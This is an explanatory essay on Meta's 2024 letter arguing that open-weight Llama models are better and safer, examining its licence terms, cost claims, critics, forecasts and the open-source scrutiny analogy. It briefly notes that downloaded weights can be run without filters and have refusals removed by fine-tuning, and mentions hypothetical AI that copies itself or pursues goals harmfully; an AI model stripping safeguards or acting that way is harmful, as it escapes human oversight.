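# Meta's 2024 argument that open-source AI is safer and better for everyone

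## What Meta released and argued on 23 July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of AI language models that anyone could download and run on their own computers. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta's main competitors, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, sold access to their models over the internet but kept the models private. Zuckerberg argued that giving models away was better for the developers who build on them, better for Meta and safer for the world, and that keeping them closed would not stop China from getting them. He was still making a version of this argument two years later. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that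 he criticised US "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs" as Meta released more downloadable models.

### Weights, fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge summaries. Meta's release post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), mentions a Brazilian non-profit start-up that uses Llama for something close to this. If the hospital buys access to a closed model, it sends every note to the developer's computers and gets the summary back. The developer can monitor how customers use the model, change the model, or cut a customer off. According to Time's report on the letter, developers choose to work this way to protect their intellectual property and so that they can monitor use and bar bad actors.

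With an open-weight model, the hospital downloads the weights instead. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a computer combines them with the incoming text to calculate a reply. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, also called parameters. Meta prepared a version compressed to one byte per weight, or about 405 gigabytes, so that it would fit on a single server. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the hospital can use its own server and patients' notes never leave the building. Meta cannot see what the hospital does with the model and cannot take it back.

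Zuckerberg calls this arrangement "open source". In software, the term has a stricter meaning and requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the program, with access to its source code. Meta did not release Llama's training data and put conditions in the model's licence, so many critics prefer the term "open-weight".

If the hospital finds the summaries too chatty, it can fine-tune the model by training it further on a few thousand of the hospital's own past summaries until its output matches the house style. IBM, a partner in the launch, pointed out in *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models* that many leading developers of closed models allow fine-tuning only case by case, only on older or smaller versions, or not at all. If the 405-billion-parameter model is too expensive to run all day, the hospital can have it write summaries for many thousands of notes and train a small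 model to imitate them, a procedure called distillation. Alpaca and Vicuna, two influential early descendants of Llama, were made this way, using text from OpenAI's larger GPT models.

Safeguards are the measures that stop harmful use. If someone on the hospital's system asks for a poison that a post-mortem would miss, the model's training should make it refuse. A separate filter may catch the request or the answer. Where a company runs the model as a service, its staff may notice a pattern of such requests and close the account. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter and has no account to close. That person can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, the method used to teach the model the hospital's style.

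### From Llama 1 to Llama 3.1

When Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers. People at universities, in government, in civil society and in industry laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case. On 3 March a link to an unauthorised copy appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the weights spread through online AI communities. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and to the code-sharing site GitHub. Both complied, but too late to matter much. Some accounts describe the leak as the accident that started Meta's strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagrees in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, his long review of the 2024 release. He thinks a leak was inevitable given how Meta had shared the weights.

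Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free to download and open to commercial use, and made an early form of the letter's safety argument. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, quoted Meta's statement that outside developers and researchers could "stress test" the models, "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community". Meta also said that outside testers had tried to provoke the model into harmful answers before release, and it published a policy forbidding criminal and military uses. Confino contrasted Meta's position with that of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, which had moved away from open releases. Sutskever had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

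Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. On 23 July it upgraded both and added a 405-billion-parameter model, which it had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) using over 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. All three models could take in 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel. Developers could download a base version, which had only been through its initial training on raw text, or a version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, which filters unsafe inputs and outputs, and Prompt Guard, which detects hidden instructions meant to hijack a model.

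Meta also changed its licence to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, including through distillation. In *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg told Rowan Cheung, the founder of the AI newsletter The Rundown, that he was most excited about "seeing people use it to distill and fine-tune their own models".

Meta's main claim was that the 405-billion-parameter model was the first open model at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest general capability of its time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports quality comparable to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, on a wide range of tasks. Meta's release post also rated the model level with two more recent ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Mowshowitz, going by Meta's own human comparisons and the first users' reports, called it the best open-weight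 model available, frontier "if you squint", and for practical purposes behind both GPT-4o and Claude.

### The bills in California and Washington

Lawmakers were then considering rules that could have limited such releases. California's SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest new models, and the ENFORCE Act in the US Congress would have given the federal government stronger powers to control exports of AI systems, possibly including model weights that anyone abroad can download. Mowshowitz noted that the California bill would not have covered Llama 3.1, because its largest model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and the bill's threshold was 10²⁶, but presumed that a large Llama 4 would exceed it. President Biden's executive order of 2023 already required developers above a computing threshold to notify the government and test for safety. According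 to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, some open-source advocates feared that the order was groundwork for outlawing open models. Among them was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime member of Meta's board, who had endorsed Donald Trump for president the week before partly for this reason. Time therefore called the letter "a deft political move" as well as a statement of principle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the ENFORCE Act cleared a House committee but lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

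### The claims in the letter

Zuckerberg opened with the history of Unix. The big technology companies once each built their own closed version, and few people expected anything else to match them. Linux, whose code anyone could change, first won users because it was flexible and cheap. Over time, he wrote, it became "more advanced, more secure" and developed a broader ecosystem than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop in a similar way, with Llama in the role of Linux.

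In the rest of the letter, Zuckerberg makes his case under three headings. The claims below roughly follow his order, and each quotes a few of his words.

On why open models are good for developers:

1. Organisations have different needs, and open weights let them "train, fine-tune, and distill" models of their own.
2. They escape dependence on one supplier. The provider of a closed model can change it, "alter their terms of use, or even stop serving them entirely".
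3. They can "protect our data", because the model runs wherever the data already sits.
4. Running the largest Llama 3.1 on one's own machines costs "roughly 50%" of what a closed model such as GPT-4o costs.
5. Open models are improving faster than closed ones and will be "the standard for the long term", so developers should invest in them now.

On why releasing them is good for Meta:

6. Meta needs a platform that no competitor controls. Zuckerberg's example was Apple and the years Meta had spent limited by "what Apple will let us build on their platforms".
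7. AI will stay so competitive that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage".
8. Meta does not live by selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for OpenAI.
9. The company has "a long history of open source projects", among them the programming tools PyTorch and React, and has gained from other people's improvements to them.

On why they are good for the world:

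10. Open models spread the benefits of AI and keep power from collecting "in the hands of a small number of companies".
11. They are safer against unintentional harm, meaning harm that the people running a system did not intend, because they are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". This is the scrutiny argument. Zuckerberg counted under this heading both the subtle influence of AI on billions of users and the catastrophic loss of control familiar from science fiction.
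12. The fair way to measure harm is to ask what a model adds to what people can already find through "Google or other search results". Researchers call this addition the marginal risk.
13. Against intentional harm, where a bad actor uses a model for that purpose, wide access favours the defenders. If everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". This is the balance-of-power argument.
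14. Closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", since China is good at espionage and most technology companies are poorly defended.
15. Closed development also "increases the chance that we don't lead at all", because open innovation is where the American advantage lies.

Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial reason to warn governments about open ones, and Zuckerberg suggested that this motive was behind some of the warnings.

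### Who welcomed the letter, and who objected

Much of the technology industry was enthusiastic. Time named Elon Musk and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey among those who praised it. Musk's recorded comments are more about the models than the reasoning. Business Insider's *Elon Musk has finally found something* (2024) quotes him calling the release "impressive" and saying Zuckerberg "does deserve credit for open-sourcing". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recommended the letter as a good survey of the arguments for an open ecosystem. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, particularly endorsed the passage on China. He thought China almost certainly had Silicon Valley's most advanced technology already, and that the United States could stay ahead only by innovating faster, which "requires more openness, not less".

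The passage on China also drew some of the sharpest replies. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile states can steal advanced AI and then proposes "to just give it to them for free". Miotti's wider worry is an offence-defence asymmetry, in which a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought this release beneficial but disagreed with the reasoning. He argued that a thief keeps a stolen model secret while a public release gives it to everyone, and he believes companies can protect their weights. Chris McKay, founder of the AI news site Maginative, said he loved the letter but then wrote a rebuttal, *The Illusion of Open Source AI*. He argued that only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so the sensible course is to secure those few, and that any open release at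 the frontier should need regulators' approval.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected to Zuckerberg's trust in large institutions. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent," he said. He argued that authoritarian states would use models like Llama for their own ends, and that poorer countries with weak institutions would suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

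Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, stressed that nobody can undo a release of weights and that users can cheaply remove the safety training. Mowshowitz shared the concern about permanence but thought the danger lay in the future. He expected Llama 3.1 to do more good than harm and said he was fine with its release. But he was dismayed that Zuckerberg, who had earlier sounded open to holding some models back, now seemed to recognise no level of capability at which Meta should stop releasing weights.

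Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, an AI safety researcher who also believes strongly in software freedom, criticized the letter on both grounds. He argued that without training data, training code and the means to repeat the training, Llama users still depend on Meta in a way that Linux users don't depend on anyone. He also pointed out that Zuckerberg argued only that open AI would be safer than closed AI, which leaves it uncertain whether either is safe enough to be good for the world.

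Other doubters questioned Meta's motives. Pigman (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, an explainer for the news agency AFP, reported their view that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the field.

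## The promises to developers, checked against licences, prices and use

Whatever Meta's motives, developers could gain from Llama if it did what Zuckerberg promised. He said developers need five things: models of their own, freedom from any single supplier, protection for their data, low running costs and a standard that will last.

Meta's promise of data protection holds for a hospital that runs Llama on its own server. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, called this kind of benefit "largely accepted" in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*. But a developer who rents Llama by the token from a cloud company sends data to that company's machines, much as a GPT-4o customer sends it to OpenAI's. Many large firms seem comfortable with this. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz,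 which owns a stake in OpenAI, asked 100 executives at Global 2000 companies in 2026, and 80% were comfortable dealing directly with a frontier laboratory. Demand for local control remains, though. IntuitionLabs also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $80 billion in 2026 on sovereign cloud services, which keep data under one country's control.

Meta's promise that developers could have their own models also holds up fairly well. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, while Meta now permits this with Llama's outputs. Mowshowitz expected this to be the main practical use of the 405-billion-parameter model, with most people then running a smaller one. OpenAI launched free fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini at almost the same time, and Lambert noted that some would see this as a response to Llama. But customers who fine-tune an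 OpenAI model never get a copy of the result and can lose access to it.

### The conditions in the Llama 3.1 licence

Everyone who downloads the models must accept a contract, which Meta prints in full on its download page, *Llama 3.1 8B*. The contract lets users copy, change and share the model anywhere in the world for free and own the changes they make, but it also sets conditions.

Llama's licence requires users to follow a use policy. Much of the policy forbids crimes such as trafficking, fraud and writing malware, but it also forbids some lawful uses, including warfare, the nuclear industry, and operating critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery. A railway could use Llama to answer passengers' emails but would breach the contract if it used Llama to help run the trains. Farrugia-Roberts found many of the prohibitions defensible and some far too broad. He also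 worried that Meta decides the doubtful cases, and asked whether Meta could rewrite the policy later, since the licence refers to it by web address.

Under a second condition, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse "in its sole discretion". The Llama 2 licence had the same limit, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals. Because the count is fixed at the release date, a start-up that later grows to a billion users keeps its rights to Llama 3.1. But Meta restarts the count with each version, as it did for Llama 3.2 and in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, so the start-up would need Meta's permission to use the next model.

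Meta's licence also requires anyone who distributes a model trained or improved with Llama, or with text that Llama wrote, to begin the model's name with "Llama". Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama" and include a copy of the licence. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the old and new contracts, shows that the earlier wording covered products that merely used Llama, and that Meta deleted the clause against using Llama to improve other companies' models. Lambert concluded from the two changes to model training that developers could now train whatever they liked on Llama's outputs, but that anything they published would carry Meta's brand. These changes would hardly affect the hospital, which publishes no models.

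The next condition, which could matter more to a publisher, ends the licence on the day a licensee sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. A newspaper that built its archive search on Llama and then concluded that Meta had trained the model on its articles would have to choose between the lawsuit and the search tool. Farrugia-Roberts thought the clause "a little on the nose", since he suspected that Meta withholds the training data because its right to use that data is unsettled. Licensees must also protect Meta against third-party claims over how they use the model.

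Meta can end the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means to enforce this. Lambert expected most companies to comply anyway, because a different name isn't worth a legal fight, and expected hobbyists to treat the new terms as permission to do as they like. He also noted that people question whether such licences are legally valid.

### Why the Open Source Initiative rejects the label

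The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit body that maintains the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for whether a software licence counts as open source. The 700-million limit conflicts with point 5 of the definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and the use policy conflicts with point 6, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023), the organisation accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, nevertheless told the technology site The Register that he was happy to see Meta widening access to powerful AI (*Metas Llama 2 is not open source*, 2023).

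In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative repeated the verdict for the Llama 3 family and added that the licence fails "freedom 0", the freedom to use a program for any purpose. That phrase comes from Richard Stallman's free software movement. The movement's own organisation, the Free Software Foundation, also rejected the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025. Slashdot's *FSF* reproduced the foundation's advice about the licence, "you should not use it".

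The open-source movement objects even to bans on weapons or fraud, because it holds that a developer building on open source should never have to ask whether the owner approves. Anyone may run Linux, including an arms manufacturer, and ordinary law deals with any crimes. Farrugia-Roberts accepted that people can reasonably disagree about what users should be allowed to do with an AI model, but he objected to Meta having the final say.

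Meta describes Llama's training data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". Lambert wrote that the release met none of the definitions of open-source AI then under discussion, because all of them asked for more information about the data. He thought the licence was closer to freeware, software that is free of charge but remains under its owner's control. The Open Source Initiative was drafting its own definition. In *Case-in-Point*, a thread on its forum about Zuckerberg's letter, several contributors feared that the draft was too weak because it asked for detailed information about the data instead of the data itself. One thought Meta could qualify by adjusting its licence and publishing some synthetic data. Another replied that Llama was nowhere near qualifying.

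Meta has some defence for calling Llama open source. A contributor to the same discussion suggested that Zuckerberg may think the existing definition was written for source code and is unsuited to language models. Farrugia-Roberts could "maybe see a case" for calling a neural network's weights the source, by analogy with the written code in an ordinary program. If one accepts the analogy, the missing data matters less. But Llama's licence still falls short of the older standard because it limits who may use the model and for what, so the Open Source Initiative said it did not need a new AI definition to judge the licence.

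### Depending on Meta for the next model

Zuckerberg also promised freedom from any single supplier. Farrugia-Roberts objected that Llama users still depend on Meta. Users can adjust a model through fine-tuning, distillation and careful instructions, he argued, but some changes are possible only in the original training. For example, fine-tuning for safety does not reliably block a dangerous ability that the base model has already learned. Fine-tuning also cannot turn Llama 2 into Llama 3.1, because the new model has to be trained from the beginning.

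Very few organisations could afford that, even with Meta's data and tools. Meta reports that training the 405-billion-parameter model alone took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the $3.44 an hour that the cloud company DigitalOcean lists for a newer chip, the H200, that many hours would cost about $106 million. Lambert's estimate for Llama 3 was also on the order of $100 million, and he thought the true figure was higher.

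Meta cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A hospital that has spent months checking a model's discharge summaries can keep using that exact model for as long as it likes, while the customer of a closed model must move when the supplier retires it. Farrugia-Roberts's objection does not take away this freedom. But the hospital's model has training data that stops in December 2023, and to get a better one the hospital must wait for Meta or another company willing to train a model at that cost and give it away.

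Other companies have also given models away. The French company Mistral released its Large 2 model the day after Llama 3.1, though only for research, and Chinese developers later released many more. Lambert saw little to keep users with Llama and expected them to move to whichever open model was best at the time. So developers depend less on Meta than on some company continuing to give away models that are expensive to build. Meta can also change its terms from one release to the next. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum quotes the Llama 4 licence, which withholds rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 are multimodal, so an EU firm that had built on Llama 3.1 had no licence to upgrade.

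Developers who rented Llama from a cloud company were less protected against losing the model than those who kept a copy. *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, from the model-hosting directory LLM Reference, gives 2026 retirement dates for the 405B model at Together AI (6 February), IBM (31 March), Databricks (15 May) and Microsoft (13 June). Amazon retired it on 7 July, and according to AWS's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, any request to the model now fails. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which compares hosts on speed and price, lists no company offering it. These customers lost the hosted model about two years after its release, as customers of a closed model might have. Unlike OpenAI's customers, they can download the weights and run the model themselves.

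### Running Llama at half the price of GPT-4o

Zuckerberg gave no calculation for his figure of "roughly 50%", which he applied both to services that answer users live and to offline work. Checking it requires GPT-4o's price, the ratio of input to output text, and an assumption about how busy the server is.

In July 2024 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. Price comparisons often assume three input tokens for every output token, which is plausible for the hospital because its notes are longer than its summaries. A job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens therefore cost $30 from OpenAI. On Zuckerberg's figure, it should cost $15 on the developer's own machines.

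The compressed 405B model fits on a server with eight H100 chips. Taking DigitalOcean's $3.44 an hour as a rough price per chip, the server costs $27.52 an hour, whether it is working or idle. To do the job for $15, it must finish in 33 minutes, writing about 510 tokens a second while also reading three times as many. Tribe AI's *Self-Hosting Llama 3.1 405B (FP8)* reports that such a server wrote 14 to 15 tokens a second with a single user sending short prompts. At that speed, the million tokens would take 19 hours and cost more than $500.

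A server can close much of this gap by handling many requests together, because its chips are idle much of the time when serving only one. Reaching 510 tokens a second would take at least 35 simultaneous requests at Tribe AI's single-user speed, and more in practice, since each request slows down as others are added. The AI commentator Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly wrote that the 50% figure required millions of dollars in dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team, little-known Meta software and dozens of simultaneous users at every hour of the year. She added that the companies most likely to have all this are the very large ones that the licence excludes.

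The server costs the same when fewer people use it, so each token costs more. IntuitionLabs cites studies of working AI chip clusters, one covering more than 20,000 chips, in which utilisation was commonly below 60% and sometimes below 50%.

OpenAI also lowered its prices. On 6 August 2024, two weeks after the letter, it released a new version of GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison noted that day. The job that had cost $30 now cost $17.50. For offline work, the fairer comparison is with OpenAI's batch service. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a survey of AI prices, reports that this service charged half price to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours, which brought the job down to $8.75.

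The table gives the cost of self-hosting as a percentage of GPT-4o's price for the same job. The first row uses Zuckerberg's $15 at full load, and each row below it spreads the server's cost over less work.

| Server's load | July 2024 price ($30) | August 2024 price ($17.50) | August 2024 batch price ($8.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 86% | 171% |
| 60% | 83% | 143% | 286% |
| 50% | 100% | 171% | 343% |
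| 25% | 200% | 343% | 686% |

A developer with a large and steady stream of users could have achieved the claimed saving in July 2024. At half load there was no saving, and after August a developer needed a nearly full server to save anything. The claim was weaker for offline work, because OpenAI's batch discount, already available in July, cut the $30 price to the same $15 that Zuckerberg claimed for Llama. These figures exclude staff. The server costs about $241,000 a year, so one or two engineers could double the bill.

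Renting Llama from a hosting company was often cheaper than running it. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* reported that DeepInfra charged $2.70 per million tokens, input or output. At that rate, a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $10.80, or 62% of GPT-4o's August price. *Prices Tumble*, a companion survey, reported that Microsoft's cloud service charged $5.33 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. The same job cost $32 there, more than even GPT-4o's July price. Lambert found launch prices of $3 to $9 for input and $3 to $15 for output. The saving depended on the host, and developers who rented gave up some control over data.

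Llama may also have saved money for developers who never used it. *Prices Tumble* argues that open-weight models push prices down because a cloud company can offer a strong model without recovering the cost of training it. This supports Zuckerberg's argument, but nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's August price cut was a response to Llama, because Google and Anthropic were competing on price at the same time.

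### What Meta gains, and who lobbies

Zuckerberg was open about Meta's own interest in open-source AI. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*, highlighted the experience of building apps under Apple's rules, which Zuckerberg called a major reason for the open approach. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, compared Zuckerberg's letter to the essays Steve Jobs used to publish to explain Apple's strategy, with the method now turned against Apple "and everyone else".

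Mowshowitz was less sympathetic. He asked two chatbots what Apple had blocked, and their answers included tracking people across other companies' apps and taking payments without giving Apple a share. Chatbot answers are weak evidence, but Apple's limits on tracking are well documented, and Meta told investors that they would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Mowshowitz argued that Apple's customers had chosen a closed system partly for these protections. Users therefore did not always want Meta to have the freedom it lost, which weakens Apple as an example of why openness is good for everyone. Apple's restrictions are still a good explanation of why Meta would not want to rent its AI from a rival.

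Lambert said the rest of Meta's strategy follows an old practice in the technology business of making a product's complements cheap. A complement is something people use with a product, as drivers use petrol with cars. Meta earns money from advertising on its social networks, and AI models help it run them. If good models become cheap for everybody, Meta loses little, but OpenAI can no longer charge much for what it sells. Meta can also use any techniques that outsiders discover while working with Llama. The doubters in Pigman's report described much the same plan in less friendly terms.

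Mowshowitz thought the argument contradicted itself. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give Llama away because others would have models just as good, but also that Meta had to build Llama, at great cost, to avoid depending on others. Both claims can be true if the rival models are all closed, since Meta would then control none of them. They are harder to reconcile once other companies also release strong open models, because Meta could download one. Lambert saw cost as another limit. He called $100 million cheap for a company of Meta's size but thought shareholders would begin to object at a billion or more.

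Zuckerberg's statement that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" is sound, but Meta also sought income from its models. Court filings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, revealed in 2025 that Meta takes a share of revenue from some companies that host Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* now also points developers to Meta's own Llama API, a service for using the models on Meta's machines.

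Zuckerberg's suspicion about his rivals' lobbying is plausible, but companies' behaviour in 2024 doesn't fully fit it. OpenAI, which had the most to lose from free models, joined Google and Meta in opposing California's SB 1047, the bill that many supporters of open models feared most. Anthropic, which also sells a closed model, cautiously supported the bill after it was amended. Some of the letter's firmest critics, including Ladish and Farrugia-Roberts, weren't selling a model.

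Others made the same charge against Meta. In *Case-in-Point*, one contributor argued that Meta was attached to the words "open source" because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the duties it places on other general-purpose models. Meta had intensified its campaign for the term in Europe at about the time it stepped up its lobbying there, and the contributor thought this was no coincidence. This inference from timing is no stronger than Zuckerberg's inference about his rivals. It does show that Meta, like OpenAI, had a financial interest in how governments treated open models. Either company could still be right about safety, and neither side can support its safety arguments by pointing to the other's motives.

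### The forecasts about Llama and its users

Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025. He also believed that most developers would begin to use mainly open models with the release of Llama 3.1.

Llama started close behind the leaders. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, written soon after the release, reports that the 405B model was fifth on a public leaderboard. Mowshowitz credited Zuckerberg with admitting that he had wrongly predicted the triumph of open models before, but expected him to be wrong again. Zuckerberg's first forecast did fail, because no Llama model led the industry in 2025. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, its launch material compared the stronger of the two downloadable models with GPT-4o, which was almost a year old. Meta later turned to closed models for its most capable work.

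The second forecast has fared no better among large companies. In 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American enterprises. According to IntuitionLabs, it found that open models' share of usage had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which gains if businesses prefer closed models, so one might discount the exact figures, but only an enormous error could turn 11% into a majority. The fall is a little less dramatic than it looks, because spending on AI infrastructure roughly doubled over the same period. If usage tracked spending, companies were using slightly more open AI and far more closed AI than a year earlier.

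The survey covers only American enterprises, while Zuckerberg was writing about developers in general. Students, hobbyists, researchers and firms in other countries may use open models much more. But the letter's promises about privacy, cost and independence should matter most to enterprises, and most of them did not choose open models.

Zuckerberg's broader claim, that open models were improving faster than closed ones, has proved more accurate. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures how long open models take to match the best closed model. In November 2024 it put the lag at about a year. By October 2025, using an index that combines scores from many tests, it estimated the average lag at around three months. Chinese developers did much of the catching up, while Meta's own models fell back.

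A gap of a few months matters little to the hospital, which needs competent summaries and might be content with last year's model. It matters more to a company selling a coding assistant, whose customers can quickly switch to a better one. That company would be paying for hardware, engineers and a monthly bill to offer a weaker product, which makes sense only if it has a particular reason to hold the weights itself. In July 2024 Mowshowitz listed the likely reasons, including private data, independence from a supplier, and uses that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid.

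## The Linux comparison and the claim that outside scrutiny makes open models safer

Zuckerberg opens his letter with the story of Linux and returns to it when he discusses safety. He writes that open-source software has historically been more secure because more people can examine it, and he expects open AI models to be safer for the same reason. Nobody can compare a world that runs on open frontier models with one that runs on closed ones, so the claim depends on the record of open-source software and on how much a language model resembles ordinary software.

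Zuckerberg's letter first separates harm that the people running an AI system intend from harm they do not. His everyday example of unintentional harm is a model that gives bad health advice. His "more futuristic" examples are a model that copies itself and a model that pursues a goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers. He puts "the majority of concerns people have around AI" in the unintentional category and concludes that open models should be "significantly safer" there. Most of the rest of his safety argument is about bad actors.

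The letter covers all this in a few sentences. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. Every harm from AI is either intentional or unintentional.
2. Most of the harms people worry about, including most of the catastrophic ones, are unintentional.
3. Unintentional harms come from flaws that the people running a system would want to repair if they knew about them.
4. The more people can examine a system, the sooner someone finds its flaws, as open-source software shows.
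5. More people can examine an open-weight model, and more closely, than a closed one.
6. Once someone finds a flaw in an open model, the repair reaches the copies people are using.
7. Therefore open models are significantly safer against most of the harms people worry about.

Zuckerberg's conclusion follows only if users want the repair and the repair reaches them, but he doesn't state either assumption. Both hold fairly well for Linux.

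### Heartbleed, xz and the record of open-source software

The usual wording of the software claim comes from the programmer and writer Eric Raymond, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named it Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. Raymond argued that with enough testers and fellow developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

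The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, an error in OpenSSL, the open-source program that encrypts traffic for millions of websites. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back, but OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one word, claim to have sent 64,000 characters, and receive the word followed by adjacent data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could read the faulty lines, but they remained in released versions for two years before researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found them in 2014. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Jim Zemlin, executive director of the Linux Foundation, said of this and similar cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". His foundation then raised money from technology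 companies to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

Someone attacked the open-source process itself through xz, a data-compression tool found in most versions of Linux and maintained by a volunteer. Accounts under false names pressed him to accept help, according to the Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software*, and he let in a contributor called "Jia Tan". In February 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* explains that the backdoor would have let an attacker run any code on an affected machine through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. The bad versions had reached some test editions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated edition, when Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that his logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the cause.

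The full headline of 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software* also credits open source with strengths, and the case supports both readings. Freund could trace a small oddity into code his employer did not own, which is much harder with a closed program. But he was not looking for an attack, and O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* warns that although one observer was enough here, most projects have too few people watching and perhaps none. Jia Tan had also hidden the malicious code in compressed files presented as test data, where people were least likely to read it. Jia Tan's route into the project, at least, has no direct equivalent for Llama, because Meta doesn't let volunteers change its weights.

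Two famous cases can't show how well scrutiny works in general. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, software researchers then at North Carolina State University, tried to measure it. For *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008), they listed every developer who had changed each of the 10,454 source files in one Red Hat Linux kernel over about 15 months. They counted a file as vulnerable if it needed a security patch after release, and only 205 files did. In 2009 they published the result that people usually quote, which is listed among Meneely's papers in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications*. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to be vulnerable than files changed by fewer. In 2010 they added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and in all three projects files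 changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to have a flaw.

Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, contrasts Raymond's law with Fred Brooks's argument that each new programmer adds to the work of coordinating everyone else. The results seem to support Brooks. But the study counts people who changed a file, while Raymond's law is mostly about people who check it. Files that many developers change may also be the complicated or important ones, which are likely to have more mistakes and which researchers search more closely.

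A 2014 study by Meneely and colleagues tests Linus's law more directly because it counts reviewers. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 security flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Files reviewed by more people were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on security repairs, so a few experienced reviewers seem to be more useful than a crowd. In Raymond's favour, Amit and Feitelson (2020) found that Google's popular open-source projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones, although a project can also have more fixes because it has more bugs.

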